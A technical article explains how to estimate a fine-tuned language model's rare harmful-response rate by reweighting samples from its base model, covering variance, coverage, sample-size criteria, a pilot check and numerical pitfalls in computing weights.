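# Estimating a fine-tuned model's rare behaviours from samples of its base model

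## The rate to be estimated and the idea of reweighting base-model responses

A large language model answers a prompt through a series of random draws, so one prompt can lead to many different responses. A model that developers have trained to behave safely may still give a harmful response once in a hundred thousand tries. Measuring a rate that low by counting takes a very large number of samples, because almost every response is harmless. An alternative is to sample responses from a different model, usually the one the developers started from before the last stage of training, and correct arithmetically for the difference between the two models. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and people in finance and manufacturing have long used it to study rare failures. It sometimes works very well with language models, but it can also give an estimate near zero for a behaviour that happens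 every day.

### Models, behaviours and rates

For statistical purposes a language model is a probability distribution over strings of text, which is how Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, define it. The model builds a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a random draw picks one, and a special end token closes the response. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

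p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(end | x, y)

The sampling settings are part of this distribution. One of them is temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw, so a reported rate is incomplete without it. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

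Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, on chosen examples or against a reward. Here p stands for the fine-tuned model, whose behaviour is in question, and q for the model that supplies the samples. In the simplest case q is the base model, the one from which the fine-tuning started. The two often stay fairly close, since reinforcement-learning fine-tuning commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes. (Usage varies. Some papers on rare events reserve "base model" for the model under evaluation, which is p.)

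The behaviour, A, is the set of responses that count as dangerous or unwanted. Nobody can list the whole set, so a judge decides whether each response belongs to it. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. It can also be another language model. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests formalising "writes buggy code" by passing the output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and checking whether the reply ends in yes. The function 1_A(y) gives the verdict on a response y, which is 1 if y is in A and 0 if not. A stricter judge defines a different A, and so a different rate, even if it makes no mistakes.

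The behaviour rate μ for a fixed prompt is then the total probability that p gives to responses in A:

μ = Σ p(y) · 1_A(y), summed over all responses y

The same name can also refer to the average of these per-prompt rates over a distribution of prompts. An average of one in ten thousand could mean that every prompt has that rate, or that one prompt in a thousand produces the behaviour a tenth of the time and the rest never do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by calling the per-prompt rate the elicitation probability. They calculate the chance of at least one bad response in n queries as 1 minus the product of (1 − μ) over those queries, where μ is each query's elicitation probability. For a million queries at one in a million each, that chance is about 63%.

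Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied another version, in which the model always outputs its most likely token and all the randomness is in the prompt. Published safety results sometimes blur the distinction. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the 4 is a count of prompts, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the card.

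### What counting costs

Direct sampling means drawing N responses from p, judging each one, and dividing the number of hits by N. The answer is right on average. Its variance is μ(1 − μ)/N, and what matters for a small rate is the variance relative to μ²:

relative variance = (1 − μ) / (μN)

For small μ this is roughly one over the expected number of hits. Suppose the true rate is one in a hundred thousand. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) think such a rate may require about a million draws. That many would yield ten hits on average and a typical error of 32%. Cutting the error to 10% takes a hundred hits, or about ten million draws. For the same error, a behaviour ten times rarer needs ten times as many draws.

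Often there are no hits. The probability of getting none in N independent draws is (1 − μ)^N, which falls to 5% when μ is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Zero hits in N draws therefore give a 95% upper bound on μ of about 3/N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and the same arithmetic applies to language models. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million draws with no hits, and one in a billion takes about three billion, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates for ordinary software.

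Even those numbers make the method look better than it is, because they assume that the run produces no hits. A model with a true rate of one in two million would meet the target comfortably, but three million draws would produce at least one hit 78% of the time. Small tests, by contrast, can fail to detect rates that are too high. Kaur calculates that a test of 313 prompts would miss a harm rate of one in a thousand 73.1% of the time.

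A run in which the behaviour never appears also leaves the lower confidence bound on its rate at zero, as Nazeri and colleagues point out. Wu and Hilton note that a sample mean of zero cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. This uncertainty matters at the scale of a popular chatbot, even if it would hardly matter for some other purposes. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and at that volume a behaviour with a rate of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times daily.

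Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety-tuned models have such tails. They tested five of these models on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak (wording designed to get round the safety training). For each request, they collected one greedy response (built from the most likely token at every step) from each model, and then 10,000 random responses at temperature 1.0. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1, and 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

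| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B failed on 1 of 313 queries in the greedy test and on 56 after repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on one response, but their failure rates differed by ten percentage points after repeated sampling. Some of the increase may come from switching from greedy to random decoding rather than from the number of tries, and even a very good judge will wrongly flag some responses out of 10,000. Still, the increase is far too large for the change in decoding alone to explain, at least for the models that almost never failed the greedy test.

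The counts don't give a good estimate of the rate for any of the rarer cases. A query with one hit in 10,000 has a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 560 in a million, a factor of more than two hundred. A query with no hits could still have a rate of three in ten thousand. The experiment already took 3.13 million responses per model, about as many as are needed under the 3/N rule to lower the bound for a single query to one in a million.

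### Reweighting responses from another model

Importance sampling starts from a piece of algebra that fits on two lines. Take the definition of μ, and multiply and divide each term by q(y):

μ = Σ p(y) · 1_A(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · 1_A(y)

μ = E_q[w · 1_A], where w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

E_q denotes an average over responses from q, and w is the importance weight. If a harmful response is twenty times as common under q as under p, its weight is 0.05, so each occurrence counts as a twentieth of a hit. The estimate from N responses is the sum of the weights of the harmful ones, divided by N. Like the estimate from direct sampling, it is right on average. The weight covers the whole response, so it is the product of the token-by-token ratios, which causes considerable trouble for long responses.

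The identity divides by q(y), so q must give some probability to every response in A that p can produce. Responses outside A contribute nothing to the sum, so q may give them zero probability. Re and colleagues state this support condition, as do Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Angell and colleagues require q to be positive wherever p is, which is sufficient but stronger than the estimate needs.

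A small invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that a user asks for a phishing email, and that only four responses are possible.

| Response | In A? | p (fine-tuned) | q (base) | w = p/q | q · w · 1_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | no | 0.900 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Advice on spotting phishing | no | 0.090 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Complete phishing email | yes | 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
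| Disclaimer, then a usable template | yes | 0.006 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | | 0.010 |

The behaviour rate μ is 0.004 + 0.006, or 1%. The reference rate r, the probability that the sampled model produces a response in A, is 20%. A hundred draws from the fine-tuned model would contain one hit on average, and none 37% of the time, while a hundred draws from the base model would contain about twenty. If those include 18 complete emails and 3 disclaimers with templates, the weighted sum is 18 × 0.025 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.90. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.9%, close to the true 1%.

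No single conversion factor would work. The complete email is four times as common as the template among the base model's harmful responses, but fine-tuning reversed the order, and the template now contributes 60% of μ despite making up only 4% of the base samples. With 15 emails and 6 templates, the estimate would have been 1.3%, with nearly all of the change due to three extra templates. How much such estimates vary depends on how unequal the weights are.

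The table also shows why the support condition is needed. If the base model never produced the disclaimer with a template, the weighted estimate would converge to the wrong value, 0.4%, and would look stable despite the error. The estimate would still be correct if the base model never produced a refusal, because a refusal is not in A.

### Why sample the base model at all

The usual reason for sampling the base model and reweighting its responses is that the behaviour is more common in them, as in the table, so a given number of responses contains more examples of it. For instance, a base model that has had no safety training may readily comply with requests that its fine-tuned version almost always refuses.

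A developer may already have thousands of base-model outputs from earlier work, with verdicts from human raters. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) applies a related form of importance sampling to AI agents. It uses records of what other agents did, including ordinary operational logs, to estimate how one agent would perform. In reinforcement learning, the same identity lets researchers estimate the current model's expected reward from responses that an earlier model generated.

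Reweighting saves more work when there are many fine-tuned versions to compare. The labels for whether each response is in A and the values of q(y) don't depend on which version is being evaluated, so both can be reused. Only p(y) has to be computed for each version. That takes one forward pass, a single run of the network over the finished text, whereas generating a response takes a step for every token. With a pool of 100,000 labelled responses and twenty versions, direct sampling at the same size would require generating and judging two million new responses, while reweighting requires two million forward passes and no new labels. However, all twenty estimates depend on the same pool, so if it happens to lack some kind of harmful response, every estimate will omit it.

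How much of this applies depends on how fine-tuning changed the behaviour. To see this, we can write the identity as μ = r × (the average weight of the base model's harmful responses). In the phishing example, μ is 0.01 and r is 0.20, so the average weight is 0.05.

*Tuning made the behaviour rarer.* Here r is larger than μ, and the average weight is below one. This is the method's natural setting, and it is common because safety tuning can suppress unsafe behaviour without eliminating it, as Yang and colleagues observe. The base model supplies plenty of examples, but they may be unlike the ones the tuned model produces, as with the emails and templates.

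*Tuning made the behaviour more common.* For example, training on user approval might raise the rate of flattery from one response in a thousand to one in fifty. The same number of samples from the base model would then contain about one-twentieth as many flattering responses, and each must be given an average weight of twenty. There is little reason to draw new samples from the base model in this case, but an existing labelled pool may still be worth rescoring.

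*Tuning created the behaviour.* A model might learn from its fine-tuning data to give a particular dangerous answer that the base model would essentially never give. The support condition can technically hold, since a network usually assigns every token some tiny probability, while r is so small that no pool of practical size contains a single example. The weighted estimate is then zero. The 3/N rule does not help, because it applies only to the model that supplied the draws. A million base-model responses without the behaviour put r below three in a million but place no bound on the fine-tuned model's rate.

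## Deciding whether the base model covers the behaviour

In the phishing example, the base model was twenty times as likely as the fine-tuned model to write something harmful, and a hundred of its responses gave a reasonable estimate. For an estimate like that, besides producing the behaviour often, the base model must produce it in roughly the same ways and proportions as the fine-tuned model. Yang and colleagues call this second condition coverage, and their formula for the variance separates it from frequency.

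### Frequency and mismatch

Let p_A and q_A be the two models' distributions over harmful responses only, so that p_A(y) = p(y)/μ and q_A(y) = q(y)/r for every y in A. The weight of a harmful response then has two factors:

w(y) = (μ/r) · p_A(y)/q_A(y)

The factor μ/r is the same for every response in A, so it adds no noise. The ratio p_A/q_A does vary, and the chi-squared divergence χ²(p_A‖q_A) measures by how much. It is the average of (p_A/q_A − 1)² over the base model's harmful responses, and it equals zero if the two distributions match. Since the ratio averages one under q_A, its square averages 1 + χ². A draw from q falls in A with probability r, so

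E_q[w² · 1_A] = r · (μ/r)² · (1 + χ²) = μ²(1 + χ²)/r

Subtracting μ² gives the variance of a single term, and dividing by μ²N gives the relative variance of the whole estimate:

relative variance = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²(p_A‖q_A)/r]

The scarcity term, (1 − r)/r, is what direct sampling would cost if the rate were r instead of μ. The mismatch term, χ²/r, is the price of unequal weights. (The formula also holds for a rate averaged over prompts, with prompt-response pairs in place of responses.)

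In the phishing example, the fine-tuned model's harmful output is 40% complete emails and 60% templates, while the base model's is 80% and 20%. The ratios of the fine-tuned shares to the base shares are 0.5 and 3, so χ² is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. With r = 0.2, the relative variance for a single response is 9, of which scarcity contributes 4 and mismatch 5. With 100 base-model responses, the relative variance is 0.09, which means a typical error of 30%. Sampling the fine-tuned model directly would require 1,100 responses to reach the same error.

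Setting this variance below the one for direct sampling, (1 − μ)/(μN), gives the condition under which base samples are the better choice at equal N:

r/μ > 1 + χ²(p_A‖q_A)

So the base model has to show the behaviour more often than the fine-tuned model, by a factor larger than the one lost to the mismatch between them. The phishing example passes easily, since the first factor is 20 and the second is 2.

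Suppose that safety tuning has cut the rate of a rarer behaviour to one in a hundred thousand, that the base model shows it in 2% of responses, and that χ² is 50, a fairly bad mismatch. A 30% error means a relative variance of 0.09, which requires (49 + 2,500)/0.09, or about 28,000, samples from the base model. Direct sampling requires about 1.1 million, or 39 times as many. Nearly all of the 28,000 are due to the mismatch, since a base model with the same r and a perfect match would require only about 540.

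The opposite case is a behaviour that tuning introduced, with μ at one in a thousand and r at one in a million. Even if the base model's rare examples matched the fine-tuned model's perfectly, making χ² zero, the scarcity term alone would require about 11 million base samples, compared with about 11,000 samples if the fine-tuned model were sampled directly.

### How many samples are enough

Variance can make the problem look harder than it is. A few responses with enormous weights may dominate the variance even if they are so unlikely that most runs never include one and still come out close to the truth. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) therefore asked how many samples make the estimate close to the true value with high probability. They proved that about exp(KL(p‖q)) samples are both necessary and sufficient, provided that the log weights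 of responses from p cluster around their average. The KL divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of ln(p/q) over responses from p.

The result gives only the order of magnitude of the number of samples needed. With e^t times exp(KL) samples, one term in the bound on the average error is e^(−t/4), so reducing that term to 30% takes about 120 times exp(KL) samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the bounds may not be tight and that they did not try to optimise them for practical use.

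For rare behaviours, where the relative error is what matters, they proved a separate version. It requires the ratio of the estimate to μ to be close to one, and it replaces KL(p‖q) with KL(p_A‖q). On A, q equals r times q_A, so

KL(p_A‖q) = ln(1/r) + KL(p_A‖q_A)

N ≈ (1/r) · exp(KL(p_A‖q_A))

Like the variance formula, this one multiplies a factor of 1/r for scarcity by a penalty for mismatch. The penalty here is exp(KL) instead of 1 + χ².

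*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) compares chi-squared and KL divergence as guides to sample size. If the weights have finite variance, accuracy over a broad class of quantities requires about χ² samples. If their variance is infinite, that criterion is meaningless and exp(KL) replaces it. The chi-squared criterion is always stricter, since KL is never larger than ln(1 + χ²). In one of the paper's examples, a bell curve shifted by two standard deviations, the KL divergence is 2 nats. The KL criterion requires about 5 samples and the chi-squared criterion about 47.

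Each can mislead. For example, suppose the behaviour can happen by a common route and an unusual one, and the base model takes the unusual route in only one of every 10,000 harmful responses.

If the fine-tuned model takes the unusual route 10% of the time, 1 + χ² is about 101, and the variance formula gives about 1,100 harmful base responses as the number needed for a 30% error. But a run with only a hundred harmful responses would almost certainly miss the unusual route, and its estimate would be just 10% too low, well within the target. The KL criterion gives about 2 harmful responses, which is closer to the number needed in this case.

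If the fine-tuned model takes the unusual route 60% of the time, KL is 4.9 nats and exp(KL) is about 130. A run with 130 harmful responses has a 99% chance of missing that route, and its estimate would then be 40% of the true rate. Seeing the route once takes around 10,000 harmful responses. The KL criterion fails because the log weights form two separate groups instead of clustering around their average.

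In the other direction, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) reviews results showing that a sample size well above 1 + χ² is enough to estimate any bounded quantity, with a mean squared error of at most 4(1 + χ²)/N when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. But this bound is on the absolute error, and its χ² compares the whole of p with the whole of q. For a rate of one in a hundred thousand, using the bound to guarantee a 30% error would require over 400 billion samples even if the two models were identical. General results about how close p is to q are therefore of little use for a rare behaviour until one conditions on A.

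In other fields, the choice of criterion sometimes makes no practical difference. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) studies rare events in systems driven by small random noise, and finds that the sample size grows at the same rate under the variance and KL criteria as the noise shrinks. There is less reason to expect the two criteria to agree for language models, because their responses are long.

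### Small differences over a long response

The KL divergence between two models over a whole response is the expected sum of their divergences at each token, including the end token, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) sets out. A difference of 0.01 nats per token is too small to notice at any one token, but it adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

The variance of the weights grows faster still. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, work it out on the assumption that the token ratios are independent. The log weight then has a variance proportional to the number of tokens, and the weight itself has variance

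(1 + χ²₁)(1 + χ²₂) … (1 + χ²_T) − 1

where χ²_t is the average divergence at token t. For small differences, the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so 0.01 nats per token corresponds to a χ² of about 0.02. Multiplying 1.02 by itself 500 times gives about 20,000.

A sum of many small independent contributions is roughly normal, which makes the weights roughly log-normal. If ln w has variance σ² under q, then KL is σ²/2 and 1 + χ² is exp(σ²), or exp(2·KL). The effective sample size (ESS), which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about N/(1 + χ²). Hence

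ESS/N ≈ exp(−2·KL)

| KL over the response | Length at 0.01 nats per token | exp(KL) | ESS/N | Samples per effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 100 tokens | 2.7 | 13.5% | 7 |
| 5 nats | 500 tokens | 150 | 0.0045% | 22,000 |
| 10 nats | 1,000 tokens | 22,000 | 0.0000002% | 490 million |

The table applies to a behaviour rate if KL is read as KL(p_A‖q_A) and the sample sizes are divided by r. With r at 2% and μ at one in a hundred thousand, as in the earlier case, but with log-normal weights and a divergence of 5 nats within A, the KL criterion gives on the order of 7,400 base samples. The variance formula gives 12 million, eleven times as many as direct sampling needs. So when responses are a few hundred tokens long, a base model that is twenty times less likely to refuse, or two thousand times as likely to misbehave, may still be of doubtful use.

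Some token-level differences between the models do not harm the estimate. Suppose the fine-tuned model begins to comply with a request once in ten thousand tries, the base model does so once in five, and the two write identically from there on. Every compliant response then has the same weight, 0.0005, and χ² within A is zero. The factor μ/r accounts for the whole difference in how often the models begin to comply. Drift in wording after that point does harm the estimate, because it varies from one harmful response to the next and so makes their weights unequal.

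If the judge can tell from the first fifty tokens whether the behaviour occurred, only those tokens need importance weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that the product of the later ratios averages one over samples from the base model, so including it adds variance without reducing bias.

A large KL also doesn't always mean that most responses have extreme weights, because KL is the mean of the log ratio and a small share of very badly covered responses can inflate it. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph-reasoning task and compared them with the distribution of their training data. The KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the problem, but the share of responses with a probability ratio above a fixed threshold did not. The paper also shows that KL limits this share: the share of responses from p with a ratio of at least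 M is at most KL/(ln M − 1). When the KL is 5 nats, this bound still allows up to 39% of responses to have a ratio above a million, and a behaviour with a rate of one in a hundred thousand could lie entirely within that share.

### When rewards produce heavy tails

Log-normal weights are an assumption about how the differences add up. For reinforcement learning, the reward itself gives another way to predict the weights. Training that maximises a reward R, with a penalty of strength β on the KL divergence from the base model, has a known ideal solution:

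p(y) = q(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(R/β) under q, and it makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight, w = exp(R/β)/Z, depends only on the reward. In this form, training only raises or lowers the probabilities of responses the base model could already give. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly describes KL-constrained training as redistributing probability within the pre-trained distribution.

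Suppose that high rewards become exponentially rarer under the base model, so that the probability of a reward above t is about C·exp(−λt) for large t. A weight exceeds s when the reward exceeds β ln(Zs), and the probability of that is

P_q(w > s) ≈ C · exp(−λβ ln(Zs)) = C · (Zs)^(−λβ)

This is a power law. Statisticians describe such a tail by its shape parameter, the Pareto k, which is one over the exponent:

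k = 1/(λβ)

A larger k means a heavier tail. The variance of the weights is finite only if k is below 1/2, and Z is finite only if k is below 1. With λ = 2, a penalty of β = 2 gives k = 0.25, which is well below both limits. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.75 gives k = 0.67, so the weights have infinite variance even though the fine-tuned model is still well defined. In that case, KL is the only one of the two criteria that is still finite.

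The tail of the weights depends on how the reward is distributed under q. If the reward is normal with standard deviation s, the weights are log-normal and KL is s²/(2β²), so the table above applies. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000, but the actual weights may be much smaller. For example, if the reward is pass or fail and the base model passes 5% of the time, every passing response has a weight of about 20 and every failing one a weight of about 0.001.

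The heavy tail may not matter for a behaviour that the reward penalises, because harmful responses then have low rewards and low weights. The very large weights belong to excellent answers outside A, which contribute nothing to the estimate. The danger is a reward that gives some harmful responses very high scores, such as a confident, detailed answer that is unsafe. Real training also stops short of the ideal solution, and much fine-tuning doesn't use a reward, so the formula is better for identifying which models are likely to cause problems for the estimate than for predicting k precisely.

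### How far tuned models move in practice

How far a tuned model moves from its base model depends considerably on the type of fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs tends to reach solutions close to the base model in KL, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given examples, can end up arbitrarily far away. *GFT* (2026) reports the same ordering for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with supervised fine-tuning moving furthest and GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, staying close. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports this ordering, but it measures KL from the original model to the tuned one. KL in that direction shows how well the tuned model p covers the base model q, whereas reweighting needs q to cover p.

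The distance is harder to estimate in absolute terms. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated it for 66 pairs of fine-tuned and base models and found a median of 0.40 bits per byte. The texts averaged 972 bytes, so this comes to about 270 nats per text, far beyond the bottom row of the table. But the texts came from the Pile, a general training corpus. A chat model's probabilities for web pages and code may have shifted a lot without much change in the responses it writes. The same method gave a median of 0.44 bits per byte for storing a model's weights in 8-bit form, a change that most users would barely notice. The figure is therefore probably a poor guide to the divergence on a model's own responses, but it gives no reason to assume that this divergence is small.

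The distance also depends on the task. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on Countdown, a number puzzle, its KL from the base model was 0.376 on Countdown and 0.040 to 0.052 on three other tasks. Training by evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and keep what works, gave less predictable results. After three stages of training, the KL on science questions averaged 2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.4 across three runs of the same recipe. A KL measured on one set of prompts, or for one training run, therefore isn't a reliable estimate for another.

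*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, has the most detailed evidence on where in a response the changes occur. The team compared the base Qwen2.5-32B's distribution with those of versions tuned by reinforcement learning, at every token of the tuned models' responses to competition mathematics problems. There was almost no difference at over 83% of positions with one training method, DAPO, and at over 98% with a more conservative one, SimpleRL. The differences were largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, throughout the response.

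Where the distributions differed, the tuned model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The few changed tokens still had a large effect on accuracy. When the team generated responses with the base model but substituted tokens from the SimpleRL model at under 4% of positions, about 38 per response, accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 8% to over 25%, matching the tuned model.

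This is encouraging for reweighting, since most token ratios would be close to one and the early shifts may be common to all the responses of interest. But the result comes from mathematical training, and safety tuning may behave differently. The team measured difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69 nats however small the base model's probability for a token. A single token with a base-model probability of one in a million could therefore ruin an estimate without standing out on that scale. If most of the difference is at a few positions, the log weight is also no longer a sum of many small independent parts, so the log-normal table becomes unreliable.

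The answer can also depend heavily on which token is measured. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports the KL from the base model at a single token for two fine-tuned models. With thinking mode disabled, the KL at the first token of the reply was 1.35 for one model and 2.44 for the other. Under the default chat template, where the base model almost always starts by opening a thinking block, the KL at the first generated token was 0.0064 and 0.95 respectively, which for the first model is more than two hundred times smaller.

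All these figures average over everything a model writes, and for a rare behaviour that is a serious limitation. The KL between two models splits exactly into three parts:

KL(p‖q) = [the KL between the two rates μ and r] + μ·KL(p_A‖q_A) + (1 − μ)·(the KL outside A)

When μ is one in a hundred thousand, 10 nats of mismatch within A is enough to ruin the estimate but adds only 0.0001 nats to the overall KL. In the earlier example of a behaviour that tuning introduced, the rate rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, which adds 0.006 nats. A developer could therefore measure the overall KL very accurately, find it small, and still not know whether the base model covers the behaviour.

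### A pilot check

The useful quantities are therefore the ones within A, and a small pilot can give a rough idea of them before a large run. One part of the pilot uses responses from the base model, and the other uses known examples from the fine-tuned model.

The first step is to draw a few hundred responses from the base model, using the prompts and sampling settings planned for the full run, and have the judge count those that show the behaviour. Six hits in 300 would put r at about 2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. No hits would put r below 1%, and whether that is a problem depends on the expected value of μ. If μ is expected to be around one in a thousand, the base model's advantage is at most a factor of ten before any penalty for mismatch, and direct sampling is probably simpler. If μ may be one in a million, a base rate of one in a thousand would still be very helpful,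 so a few thousand more responses are worth drawing.

Next, collect examples of the behaviour that the fine-tuned model itself produced, and compute the probability of each under both models. The reason for doing this is a convenient identity. Averaged over the fine-tuned model's own harmful responses, the weight is

E_{p_A}[w] = (μ/r) · (1 + χ²(p_A‖q_A))

Base samples beat direct sampling when r/μ > 1 + χ², which is equivalent to this average being below one. The examples are therefore enough to check the condition, even if μ, r and χ² are unknown. In the phishing case, the average is 0.4 × 0.025 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.10, so base samples are about ten times as efficient. The average is 0.026 in the case with a χ² of 50, and 1,000 for the behaviour that tuning introduced.

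Together, the two parts of the pilot also give an estimate of 1 + χ². It is the average weight of the fine-tuned model's examples divided by the average weight of the base model's own hits, which is μ/r. In the phishing case, the estimate is 0.10/0.05 = 2. If the two averages are similar, the models misbehave in similar ways. If the fine-tuned model's examples have much larger weights, it is misbehaving in ways that are rare for the base model.

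The individual weights matter as well as the average. If nineteen examples have weights near 0.001 and one has a weight of 5, the average is 0.25 and the condition holds. But that one example suggests that around a twentieth of the behaviour comes through a route the base model seldom takes, and reading the response will often reveal the route. If thirty independent examples include no large weight, the 3/N rule puts the share of the behaviour with large weights below 10%.

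In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) similarly computed the average log probability that three versions of a Qwen coding model gave to 400 texts from each of several datasets. The versions were the base model, its instruction-tuned version, and a further version tuned on code with security holes.

| Dataset | Base | Instruction-tuned | Tuned on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | −171 | −235 | −165 |
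| Insecure code | −50 | −105 | −18 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | −95 | −124 | −82 |

Only the difference between the two models' log probabilities matters for coverage. A log probability of −171 is not a problem in itself, because any particular text of that length is extremely improbable under any model. For toxic answers, the instruction-tuned model's log probability is 64 nats below the base model's, so the importance weights are tiny and the base model appears to cover these texts amply. For insecure code, the log probability under the model tuned on it is 31 nats above the base model's, which gives a typical weight of more than ten trillion. Samples from the base model would therefore be useless for estimating how often the tuned model writes that kind of code.

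Giordani's results can also mislead, because none of the texts were sampled from the model under evaluation. The last version had been trained on the insecure code itself, which probably exaggerates the gap. The instruction-tuned model gave lower probabilities than the base model to every dataset, including harmless ones such as Alpaca, so much of the drop for toxic answers may reflect a general shift towards its own style of writing. If the model has its own way of phrasing a toxic answer, the base model may cover that phrasing far less well than it covers the dataset's.

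Examples for the pilot should therefore come from the fine-tuned model, on the same prompts and at the same settings. The most likely sources are earlier safety tests and incident logs. Responses obtained with a jailbreak come from a different distribution and may reach the behaviour in ways that hardly ever occur otherwise. A behaviour with a rate of one in a hundred thousand may have only two or three suitable examples, or none.

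Base samples alone can't show whether the base model covers the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues point out that weights can look stable in a finite batch even when the batch has missed some routes to the behaviour, and that estimates of χ² from such a batch are least reliable where coverage is worst. Without examples from p to check against, a base model with a high r may be an excellent source of samples, or it may be producing hundreds of harmful responses of a kind that the fine-tuned model no longer gives.

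## Computing the weights correctly

The calculations so far assume exact values of p(y) and q(y). In practice, software computes both one token at a time, and a small error repeated at every token can change the weight of a long response by a factor of a hundred. This error can't be detected from the final estimate alone, because a rate of one in a thousand looks as plausible as one in a hundred thousand.

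### The scoring procedure

1. Sample responses from q. For each one, store the token ids (the numbers that identify tokens in the vocabulary), the log-probability of each token under the distribution that the sampler actually drew from, and the reason the response ended.
2. Feed the same ids to p in one forward pass, after p's own version of the prompt, and read off the log-probability that p gives to each response token.
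3. At each token, subtract q's log-probability from p's, and add up the differences over the response.
4. Exponentiate the total.

L = Σₜ [ln p(yₜ | earlier tokens) − ln q(yₜ | earlier tokens)]

w = exp(L)

The exponential comes last because the probability of a whole response is often too small for a computer to store. At an average of −1.6 nats per token, a 500-token response has a probability of e^(−800), which even 64-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing one such probability by another then means dividing zero by zero, even though L may be only −4.

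The sum needs 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next value above 1 is 1.0078 (Qi, Liu et al., 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*). Between 256 and 512, BF16 values are 2 apart, so a running total near −400 could only change in steps of 2 nats. Saving probabilities instead of their logarithms is also risky, because BF16 rounds 0.999 to 1. Over a thousand tokens with that probability, the error adds up to about 1 nat.

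### Temperature and truncation

Sampling at temperature T raises every token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose q gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler runs at temperature 0.7. It then draws the tokens with probabilities 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. If the software logs the original probabilities, the log weight is too high by 0.023 nats per token on average, or about 11 nats over 500 such tokens.

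The two models may run at different temperatures. The numerator needs the settings at which people will use p, and the denominator needs those of the sampling run. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists probabilities reported at the wrong settings among the faults that engineers can remove entirely, by having the sampler report probabilities under the distribution it drew from.

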